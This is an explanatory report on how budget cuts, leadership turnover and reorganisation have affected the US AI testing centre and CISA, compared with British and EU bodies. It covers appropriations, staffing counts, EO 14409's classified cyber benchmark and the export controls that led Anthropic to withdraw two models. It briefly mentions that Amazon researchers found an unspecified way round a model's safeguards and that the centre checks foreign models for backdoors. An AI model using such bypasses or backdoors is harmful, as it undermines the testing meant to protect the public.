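# How budget cuts and reorganisation have affected government AI safety and cybersecurity bodies

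## What these bodies do and how their capacity can change

Since 2023 several governments have set up small expert bodies to test frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and to write guidance for the people who build and use them. Older cybersecurity agencies do related work, warning about software flaws and helping when someone breaks into a network. From early 2025 the United States government cut staff, replaced leaders and reorganised offices in both fields, while Britain and the European Union gave their AI bodies more money or stronger legal powers. It is hard to judge how much the American changes affected the agencies' work, because some announced cuts may never happen and an agency may still be able to do its job after a real cut.

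### Four bodies

The US AI centre sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. It began in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions, has no law of its own, and cannot compel companies to do anything. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes "voluntary agreements" with AI developers. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

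Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018 as part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA helps protect federal civilian networks and the country's critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. It can order federal civilian agencies to fix a security flaw by a deadline. It has few powers over private companies and relies mostly on advice and cooperation.

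Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up without a statute, and it tests companies' models by agreement. The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up as part of the Commission in early 2024, has a firmer legal basis, because the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand information from makers of general-purpose AI models and fine them.

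The two American bodies also depend on each other. In November 2024 the US AI centre formed a taskforce to test models for national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists CISA, the National Security Agency and ten Energy Department laboratories among the first members. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The centre can therefore use people and equipment that its own budget does not cover, but it could lose some of that help if a partner shrinks.

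### Three names for one centre

The US AI centre has had three names, so the name used in a document depends on when it was written. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced it as the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute the same week Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test new systems.

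President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute survived. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a new name that never took effect. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the centre six duties, including serving as industry's main government contact for testing, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, assessing foreign rivals' systems, and resisting burdensome regulation abroad. The duties no longer included authenticating AI-generated content. Even so, the centre stayed within NIST, and the news site FedScoop judged its primary role "more or less the same".

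The centre's current name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026. According to the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*, the order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The legal definition stayed the same, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using by 12 October. The six duties on the centre's page match the 2025 list almost word for word. Apart from the new term, the main difference is that "NIST staff" has replaced references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The renaming alone is therefore poor evidence of any change in what the centre can do. In December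 2026, Giella (2026) found some agencies still writing "AI", as reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

NIST's AI Safety Consortium, which promotes guidelines and standards, is easy to confuse with the centre but is a separate group. It became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026 (The National, 2026).

### Evaluation, standards and incident response

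Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. According to NIST, the US AI centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026. The centre did not need the developer's permission because the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. For pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its public release, the developer has to grant access.

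Standards work produces shared methods, so that two laboratories testing the same model can compare results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sets out draft practices for scoring language models with automated tests, with comments due by 31 March 2026. Such documents are voluntary, so their influence depends on companies and other agencies choosing to adopt them.

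Incident response covers detecting an attack or failure, containing it and restoring service. In June 2024 CISA rehearsed incident response for AI systems with more than 50 experts from government and industry at a Microsoft site in Virginia. SecurityWeek reported that the exercise dealt with events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of systems connected to it, and that are serious enough to require intervention. That definition covers a hacked model but probably not a chatbot that gives dangerous advice while working normally.

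The functions overlap in practice. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan asked NIST to help include AI in incident response standards, and *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from NIST and the centre, takes up that request. If this standards work slows, responders elsewhere may have less guidance.

### How a US agency gets its money

Congress funds most agencies one fiscal year at a time, from 1 October to 30 September. The president starts the process with a budget request, which is due by law in early February but is often late. The request might propose $70 million for a hypothetical agency that has $100 million this year, but that figure has no legal force.

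The House and Senate appropriations committees then write their own bills, and amend and vote on them in meetings called markups. The House committee might settle on $85 million and the Senate committee on $100 million. The agency's budget changes only when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, which makes it an appropriation. If the final figure is $95 million, the agency's budget has fallen by 5 per cent, even though earlier news reports accurately described proposals for a 30 per cent cut, a 15 per cent cut and no cut.

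Congress often misses the 1 October deadline for annual funding. It can then pass temporary funding, known as a continuing resolution, usually at about the previous year's rate and with a bar on new projects. Otherwise, funding lapses. The law forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not provided, so managers send most staff home. Only excepted staff, mainly those who protect life and property, keep working, and they generally aren't paid until the lapse ends. NIST and CISA are funded through different appropriations bills, so a lapse can close most of one while the other stays open.

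A law that establishes a body or authorises spending on it does not provide the money. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the US AI centre into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The committee's vote did not make the bill law, and even after enactment the centre would need a separate appropriation.

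People often mistake a proposed cut for an enacted one, partly because the budget request comes first and gives the most detail, often down to the number of posts in each programme. The final law arrives months later and may give only a total for a large account, without listing small units within it. Another reason is that managers sometimes act on a request before Congress votes, by freezing hiring, letting contracts end or encouraging people to leave. The workforce then shrinks even if Congress goes on to reject the cut.

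### Three ways of counting staff

Staff figures also need care because they can measure different things. Authorised positions are the posts an agency has permission to fill, including the empty ones. Full-time equivalents measure paid time. The agency adds up its employees' regular hours over the year, including paid leave, and divides by the hours in one full-time year, about 2,080. Headcount is the number of people on the payroll on a given day.

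Suppose an agency with 1,000 authorised positions starts the fiscal year with 900 full-time employees, the same number it had throughout the previous year. Halfway through the year, 300 of them leave and nobody replaces them. Headcount falls by a third, to 600. Full-time equivalents for the year fall by only a sixth, to 750, because the people who left worked for half the year. Authorised positions stay at 1,000. The following year, full-time equivalents fall again, to 600, although nobody else has left.

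Headcount and full-time equivalents include employees who have agreed to resign and are on paid leave until they go, even though they no longer do any work. None of the three counts includes contractors, who do much of the work at some agencies.

### From a cut to a loss

An agency's capacity is what it can actually do. It rests on five inputs, and money is only one of them.

| Input | How it can fall | What would show it |
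|---|---|---|
| Money | Congress enacts less, or managers move funds elsewhere | The appropriation and the agency's spending records |
| Staff | People leave and nobody replaces them | Headcounts on two dates, with the skills of those who left |
| Leadership | A director departs and the post stays vacant | Dates of appointments and departures |
| Access to models or data | A developer ends an agreement, or a partner stops sharing data | The agreements, and a list of models tested before release |
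| Authority to act or publish | Superiors take over decisions or hold back reports | Laws and orders, and finished reports that never came out |

More of one input does not always make up for less of another. Extra money will not give the US AI centre access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses, because its agreements with developers are voluntary. A team that loses its only two specialists in biological weapons may be worse off than one that loses ten generalists, even though its headcount falls by less.

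Inputs make it possible to carry out activities such as running tests, drafting guides and sending warnings. These activities are supposed to lead to outcomes, such as a developer fixing a weak safeguard before release or a hospital blocking an intruder. A NIST report uses similar reasoning to sketch a way to judge whether an AI standard meets its goals. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes the method as a "theory of change", a written account of how each step should lead to the next. The same approach works for an agency under pressure, but each link between steps needs its own evidence.

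The basic way to assess whether a cut in staff or funding reduced a body's activity is to compare similar work before and after the cut, using measures such as how many models the body tested, how long it took to issue a warning and how many requests for help it turned down. Worse figures after the cut do not prove that the cut was responsible. Managers may have changed priorities or moved testing into classified channels, where the public no longer sees the results. The evidence that the cut was responsible is stronger if teams that lost people slowed down while similar teams that kept theirs did not, or if internal records list staffing as the reason for a backlog. Timing can also mislead, because a report published three months after a wave of departures may contain work done before it.

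The link from a body's activity to outcomes is the hardest to establish. A serious cyberattack after a cut proves little by itself, since serious attacks happened before the cut too. An investigation would provide much better evidence if it found that a warning was late because a post was empty, and that the victim would have acted on an earlier warning. Other organisations, such as security companies, might also send the warnings that a government agency no longer sends, which would reduce the harm to the public. A year without a serious attack is weak evidence that a cut did no harm, because much of what an incident response team provides is spare capacity for an emergency that may not come that year.

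## The US AI centre's money and staff

Congress has not cut the US AI centre's appropriation, which has been about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. A two-year loan raised the total to about $15 million in 2025 and 2026. In April 2026 the Trump administration requested $27 million for the centre, in a budget that would also cut NIST as a whole by more than half. By early December Congress had enacted neither change and the loan had ended, so the centre probably has less money now than it had a year ago.

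### Ten million dollars and a loan

The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 figure comes from an explanatory statement, which Congress attaches to a funding law to tell agencies how to divide large sums. According to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, the statement sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for the centre, so NIST could have given the centre less and still followed the statement.

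The centre's $10 million is part of the $55 million, and the other $45 million pays for AI work elsewhere in NIST. According to slides NIST presented to its outside advisers (NIST, 2026), its Information Technology Laboratory tests generative AI, studies the effects of AI systems in use and drafts standards, all separately from the centre.

The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which gives federal agencies money up front for technology projects. It was worth $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank on science and technology policy. The fund approved it before the centre took on its 2025 duties, for the narrower purpose of building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, and helping federal agencies adopt AI safely. The think tank still counts it as part of the centre's budget because the work overlaps.

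| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Loan | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $10 million | None | About $10 million |
| 2025 | About $10 million | About $5 million | About $15 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | About $5 million | Up to $15 million |
| 2027, until 11 December | Temporary funding, at about the 2026 rate | Loan period over | About $10 million, if the rate continues |

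The loan is hard to trace in NIST's accounts. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a $4.3 million transfer "for IT modernization" in 2025 from the General Services Administration, which houses the fund. This may be the first instalment, but the entry doesn't name the loan. The 2026 column has no matching transfer.

If the centre has spent the loan and nothing has replaced it, its funding has fallen by about a third since September 2026. Nobody proposed this cut, and Congress never voted on it. NIST could reduce the cut by moving money from elsewhere. The Institute for Progress estimates that NIST's managers can redirect roughly 70 per cent of the account that pays for its laboratories. However, the words "up to" in the 2026 statement may discourage them from giving the centre much more than $10 million.

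### How many people work there

The centre has no reliable public headcount. ABC News reported in November 2026 that staff had left, but not how many. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's staff at more than three times the centre's.

According to its budget documents, NIST had 93 authorised positions for AI in 2026, which it expected to amount to 82 full-time equivalents. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, including the Information Technology Laboratory's, so the centre's own payroll must be well below 82. They exclude contractors and anyone on loan from another agency.

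The centre, then called an institute, looked vulnerable in February 2025, when the administration told agencies to dismiss probationary employees, who are mostly in their first year or two in a job. It had existed for little more than a year, so nearly everyone there was a recent hire. It is unclear how many of the people NIST dismissed that year worked there. NIST's later figures suggest that it made up any losses in AI, at least in authorised positions. Between 2025 and 2026, the authorised positions in its main research account fell by 8 per cent, from 2,675 to 2,450, while those for AI rose from 81 to 93. But the AI total could hide the loss of an experienced tester if NIST later created a junior post elsewhere in its AI programme.

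Money may not have been the centre's main constraint in 2025. NIST had $51.0 million for AI that year and committed only $38.2 million of it. It planned to commit $70.0 million in 2026, using leftover money to exceed that year's appropriation. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, including the centre's, but they are consistent with slow hiring. In March 2026 NIST asked its advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

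### The request for 2027

NIST has published two figures for the centre's part of the 2027 budget request. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, shows the centre's funding rising from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The formal submission to Congress gives $27 million, which is $16 million more than the base of $11 million. The Institute for Progress also uses the $27 million figure.

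According to the submission, NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17.0 million, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million. Of that increase, $16.1 million is new money for the centre and $0.9 million covers rising costs across all of NIST's AI work. The slides appear to credit the full $17.0 million to the centre, which would explain the gap, so $27 million is the better figure. The $11 million base is $1 million above the maximum in the 2026 explanatory statement. NIST's AI budget for 2026 was also $1 million above the statement's minimum of $55 million, and the same $1 million may account for both differences.

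About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models to find their capabilities, weaknesses and risks to national security. Another $5 million would go to research and to publishing evaluations of frontier models. NIST would add 34 positions, including AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. It counts these as 25 full-time equivalents in the first year because hiring takes time.

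NIST also forecast that with the increase the centre would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to 12 a year by 2029. Without it, the centre would publish four in 2027 and five a year from 2029. Agencies rarely state in advance what a sum of money should achieve, as NIST did here. However, the number of published reports has been a poor measure since June 2026, when the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

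### Cuts to the rest of NIST

AI was the only NIST programme for which the administration sought an increase. The request would cut NIST's total by $993 million, from $1,847 million to $854 million, which the administration justified as reducing "wasteful spending" (Government Executive, 2026). Gates and Szakal's figures, in millions of dollars, show where the cut would fall.

| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House committee |
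|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Support for manufacturers | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Buildings and maintenance | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Projects chosen by members of Congress | 0.0 | 663.2 | 0.0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

Two thirds of the $993 million consists of one-off projects that members of Congress added for 2026, many of them outside NIST. Without those projects, the proposed cut is $330 million, or 28 per cent, which is still severe. More than half of the $330 million would come from ending federal support for a network of centres that advise small manufacturers. The laboratories would lose $115 million, with quantum research and biotechnology each cut by about a third from their 2026 levels. The AI centre relies on NIST for buildings, computer systems, hiring and legal advice, so deep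 cuts elsewhere in NIST could slow its work even while its own budget grew.

The one-off projects also distort the figures for the previous year, 2026. The administration had asked for a cut of $325 million, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Congress refused, and a summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee says the final law rejected a $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work. NIST's total rose by 60 per cent that year, but the money for its laboratories fell by about $13 million.

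Congress has moved slowly on the 2027 budget. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would keep the support for manufacturers but give NIST's laboratories slightly less than the administration requested. Gates and Szakal list no separate House figure for the centre. If NIST received the House amount and still gave the centre its $16 million, its other laboratories would face cuts at least as deep as those in the request.

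On 1 September the House passed temporary funding to keep the government running until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five funding bills on 12 November. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which covers NIST, the committee expresses general support for AI research there. Negotiators were still working on the final amounts later that month, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Until they finish, the centre has no new money for the 34 positions.

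### What the money could buy

The Institute for Progress listed the tasks given to the centre in the administration's AI Action Plan and Lutnick's 2025 announcement, estimated the staff and other resources each would need, and costed two versions of the centre. A "limited" centre, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests on new models for the most serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and write baseline standards. It would have little capacity to work with companies, foreign governments or intelligence agencies. An "equipped" centre, at $84 million, could do all the listed tasks.

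| Work at an equipped centre | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |
| Subtotal for the four workstreams | $52.0 million |
| Managers and support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | $32.0 million |
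| Total | $84.0 million |

The $27 million request would therefore pay for roughly the limited version. The think tank notes that officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models that are much better at carrying out cyberattacks on their own.

Most of the model's costs are for people. It takes a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, equipment and other running costs. That comes to about $350,000 a year per technical employee. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people but leaves nothing for large computing bills or outside contracts. The model also adds 10 per cent to staff costs for further overhead, then 10 per cent of the new total for contracts and 8 per cent for computing. With those additions, $10 million supports about 22 people,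 including managers and support staff. The same calculation gives about 57 people for the limited centre and 185 for the equipped one.

The estimate of $350,000 per person can be checked against NIST's 2027 request. The 34 positions in the request have an average salary of about $146,000, a quarter less than the model assumes. With the same multiplier, each person would cost about $262,000, and $10 million would pay for 38 people. But NIST expects to spend more on equipment, communications and other running costs than the multiplier allows. If grants, research contracts and other bought-in services are left out, as in the think tank's estimate, the request comes to about $382,000 per full-time equivalent, or 26 people for $10 million. Some of that is probably the cost of setting up new teams. The estimate of 28 people is therefore reasonable, although NIST's lower planned salaries may not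 attract the people it wants.

The total of $84 million is less certain. The think tank says it assumed one support employee for every six to ten technical staff. If the $52 million for the four workstreams is all staff cost, that ratio and the published percentages give a total of $74 million to $79 million, so the remaining $5 million to $10 million must come from details in the full spreadsheet. The model may also count some overhead twice, because the multiplier of 1.8 already includes running costs before the extra 10 per cent is added.

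These points matter less than the number of staff, because nearly every other cost in the model is a percentage of staff costs. Needing a fifth fewer people would cut the total by about $17 million, while doubling the share for computing would add only about $6 million. The think tank based its staff numbers on conversations with organisations that test AI models and on comparisons with bodies such as UK AISI. The people it consulted know the work well, but many of them would also like a larger government tester. The Institute for Progress itself signed an April 2026 letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that urged Congress to increase funding for NIST and the centre.

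The model counts much of the cost of developing evaluations as an early investment, assuming that a finished test can run for many years before it needs major updates. That also looks optimistic, because tests of AI capabilities have often become too easy within a year or two. If that continues, the engineers who build tests could not move on to running them, and the centre would need to hire more people or accept weaker tests. However, the think tank expects other agencies to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which could reduce the number of specialists the centre needs to employ.

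### Bills to fund the centre and put it into law

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has led the effort in Congress to give the centre a legal basis and more money. With Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, he drafted the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million for the centre. The draft would also move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the independent organisations that audit AI models. It would also override many state AI laws. Transformer reported in July 2026 that Democratic opposition to that part had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Neither sponsor had introduced it by then.

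Obernolte's narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has advanced further. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would make the centre permanent, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Under the committee's text, the Commerce Secretary could also study whether the centre should become a separate agency within the department, and what powers and funding it should have (House Science Committee, 2026).

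The $20 million figure reflects a procedural limit, not an estimate of the centre's needs. According to Transformer, a House rule bars new bills from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and the sponsors raised the centre's amount to that ceiling. Transformer's sources said the rule stopped amendments for a larger sum before they could be formally introduced. Roll Call, however, reported that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million, called the lower figure "insufficient" and then withdrew the amendment. The Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher amount but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Both accounts are consistent with members accepting $20 million to keep the bill moving.

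More money might not lead to as much hiring as the cost model suggests, because the bill limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre may employ. Obernolte proposed removing that limit as well, but withdrew the amendment after acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right number.

At a House hearing in July, Obernolte told Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that the centre would probably need "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" but did not endorse a figure. He said that the government struggled to recruit people who could test AI models because they could earn far more in private companies, and that he wanted the centre to attract them for short "tours of duty". His answer supports spending more on each employee, in which case $10 million or even $20 million would pay for fewer people. Obernolte had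 told the committee in June that it was impossible to know exactly how much the centre needed, so his $100 million is a rough judgement and does not confirm the Institute for Progress's similar figure of $84 million.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do much the same work as now, "maybe a little bit better". Transformer argued that establishing the centre in law would help protect it from political pressure and make it harder for a hostile administration to close. That stability might also help the centre recruit.

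A separate bill, the EPIC Act, would create a nonprofit foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including fellowships and joint projects at the centre. The Institute for Progress supports the foundation as an addition to public money. It would be a poor substitute for that money, because the centre would be less independent if the companies whose models it tests helped pay for its work.

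None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The AI Security and Innovation Act still needs votes in the full House and the Senate, and any bill Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

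## Who runs the US AI centre and who decides on models

Arvind Raman, NIST's director, has also been acting director of the US AI centre since July 2026, after two other directors left within three months. The centre tests models but has no power to block their release. Under EO 14409, the executive order of 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models need special review. The NSA runs US electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks. White House and cabinet officials also intervened directly in June 2026 by imposing export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, even though the centre had been testing the models' safeguards.

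### What changed in June 2025

The Department of Commerce published a new list of duties for the centre when Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. The table compares these duties with the main tasks in the department's November 2023 announcement.

| Subject | Institute, November 2023 | Centre, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Write guidelines on measuring and improving security, and help industry develop voluntary standards |
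| Testing | Give researchers places to test new systems | Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security |
| AI-generated content | Work on ways to authenticate it | None listed |
| Foreign systems | None listed | Assess rivals' models, how widely people adopt them, and whether they contain backdoors |
| Foreign regulation | None listed | Oppose rules abroad that burden American companies |

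The change was smaller in practice than the table suggests. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the old institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before and after release. The institute had also set up the taskforce on national security risks. The 2025 list includes that work and adds the assessment of foreign systems. The six duties don't include the word "safety", but they still cover tests for help with biological or chemical weapons, which many people would call safety work.

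Under the 2025 list, the centre leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies on others. So when the White House decided in 2026 that tests of cyber capabilities should be classified, the centre had no strong claim to run them, especially as no law sets out its duties.

### Changes of director

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office and four months before the reorganisation. She had been an economic adviser in Biden's White House, and such appointees often leave when the presidency changes party.

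Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lasted four days in April 2026. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign because the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic, an account repeated in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

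The reported reason for Burns's removal is plausible, because in February the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused it unrestricted use of its models. But not all of the government was hostile to Anthropic. The NSA was reportedly using the company's Mythos Preview model when Burns left. Transformer attributes his removal only partly to the dispute with Anthropic, and no official has publicly confirmed that account.

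Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July 2026, three months after his appointment. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that the appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. In its April statement, Commerce called Fall the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, but mentioned no time limit. Officials may have agreed privately on a short term, but the public record doesn't show it.

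Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had become NIST's director only on 30 June. The department expected to name a permanent director for the centre within weeks of Fall's resignation. More than three months later, in November, ABC News reported that the post was still vacant.

Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models as it always had, despite this turnover. The vacancy is more likely to have weakened the centre in disputes with other agencies, because Raman also runs the rest of NIST and has had little time to build relationships in Washington.

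### Who decides under EO 14409

EO 14409 covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", such as a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It does not set up tests for biological or chemical weapons. The third section of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies until 1 August to create a testing process and a voluntary framework for developers.

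| Task | Who leads | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark and design the framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The White House, and the Commerce Department through NIST's director |
| Make the determination on covered frontier models | NSA's director | The national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, other defence officials |

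The three lead agencies first build a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests that measure what a model can do in a cyberattack. They also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

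The order is somewhat unclear about the NSA director's role. Just after the passage on the threshold, it says the director will make "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has reached it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy research group, interprets it as both in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

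Developers do not have to take part, and the order rules out using its third section to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order provides no new money, so agencies must pay for the work from existing budgets, and that it does not settle which organisations should do the technical work on the benchmark.

The order never mentions the US AI centre. The centre's only formal link to the process is through NIST's director, whom the lead agencies must consult on the benchmark and the framework. The NSA's director does not have to consult NIST when making the determination. NIST's limited role was also a late addition. The lobbying firm BGR compared the signed order with a draft from May and found that the White House had added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to consult (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*,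 2026). The other notable change was to the period of government access, for which the draft allowed 90 days and some people in the industry had wanted 14.

The centre kept its duties from 2025, including its agreements with developers and its work on foreign models and chemical and biological risks. It may also do some of the testing under the new order. Transformer reported that the centre was expected to play a "crucial" role, and Reuters described it in October as part of the framework for testing models before deployment. If so, the centre could run tests while the NSA decides what the results mean.

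That division of work was in dispute from the start. A week after Trump signed the order, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, then wrote to two of the officials involved, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked them to let the centre work alongside the agency, arguing that leading AI companies already trusted the centre's experts.

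### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework in early August 2026 and went through it with selected companies on 4 August. It did not plan to publish the document, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). EO 14409 requires the benchmark to be kept secret, but it neither requires nor forbids publication of the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials did not let people at the meeting scan or photograph the final version, so even the companies taking part relied largely on memory.

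The public knows about the framework's contents only through anonymous sources. The fullest account is another article from August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It describes a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either. A company outside the meetings therefore can't easily tell whether its next model would be covered. The framework excludes open-weight models, including Chinese ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The centre's assessments of such models remain separate from the new process.

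During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release, which makes the results more relevant to the final product but leaves less time to fix any serious problems testers find. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. This could bring in more expertise, but it would make it harder to tell who is responsible for a delay or a mistake.

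Critics on the left and right doubt that the process is really voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued in June that the order had in effect made approval compulsory. It cited the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. After August, the liberal Center for American Progress made a similar case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers can legally refuse a review under EO 14409, but the government has other powers it can use against a company that releases a model without its support, and it used one of them ten days after Trump signed the order.

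### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defence against cyberattacks. Government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

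On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Cairncross, Lutnick and others held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the technique was narrow. Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded, and they cited the NSA's review of Amazon's findings as proof, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The White House says it acted only after spending hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but Anthropic says it received a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

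The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5.21 pm and barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Fortune (2026), the order was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

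The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority for it. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often done this for sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never before applied the power to every foreign national in the world.

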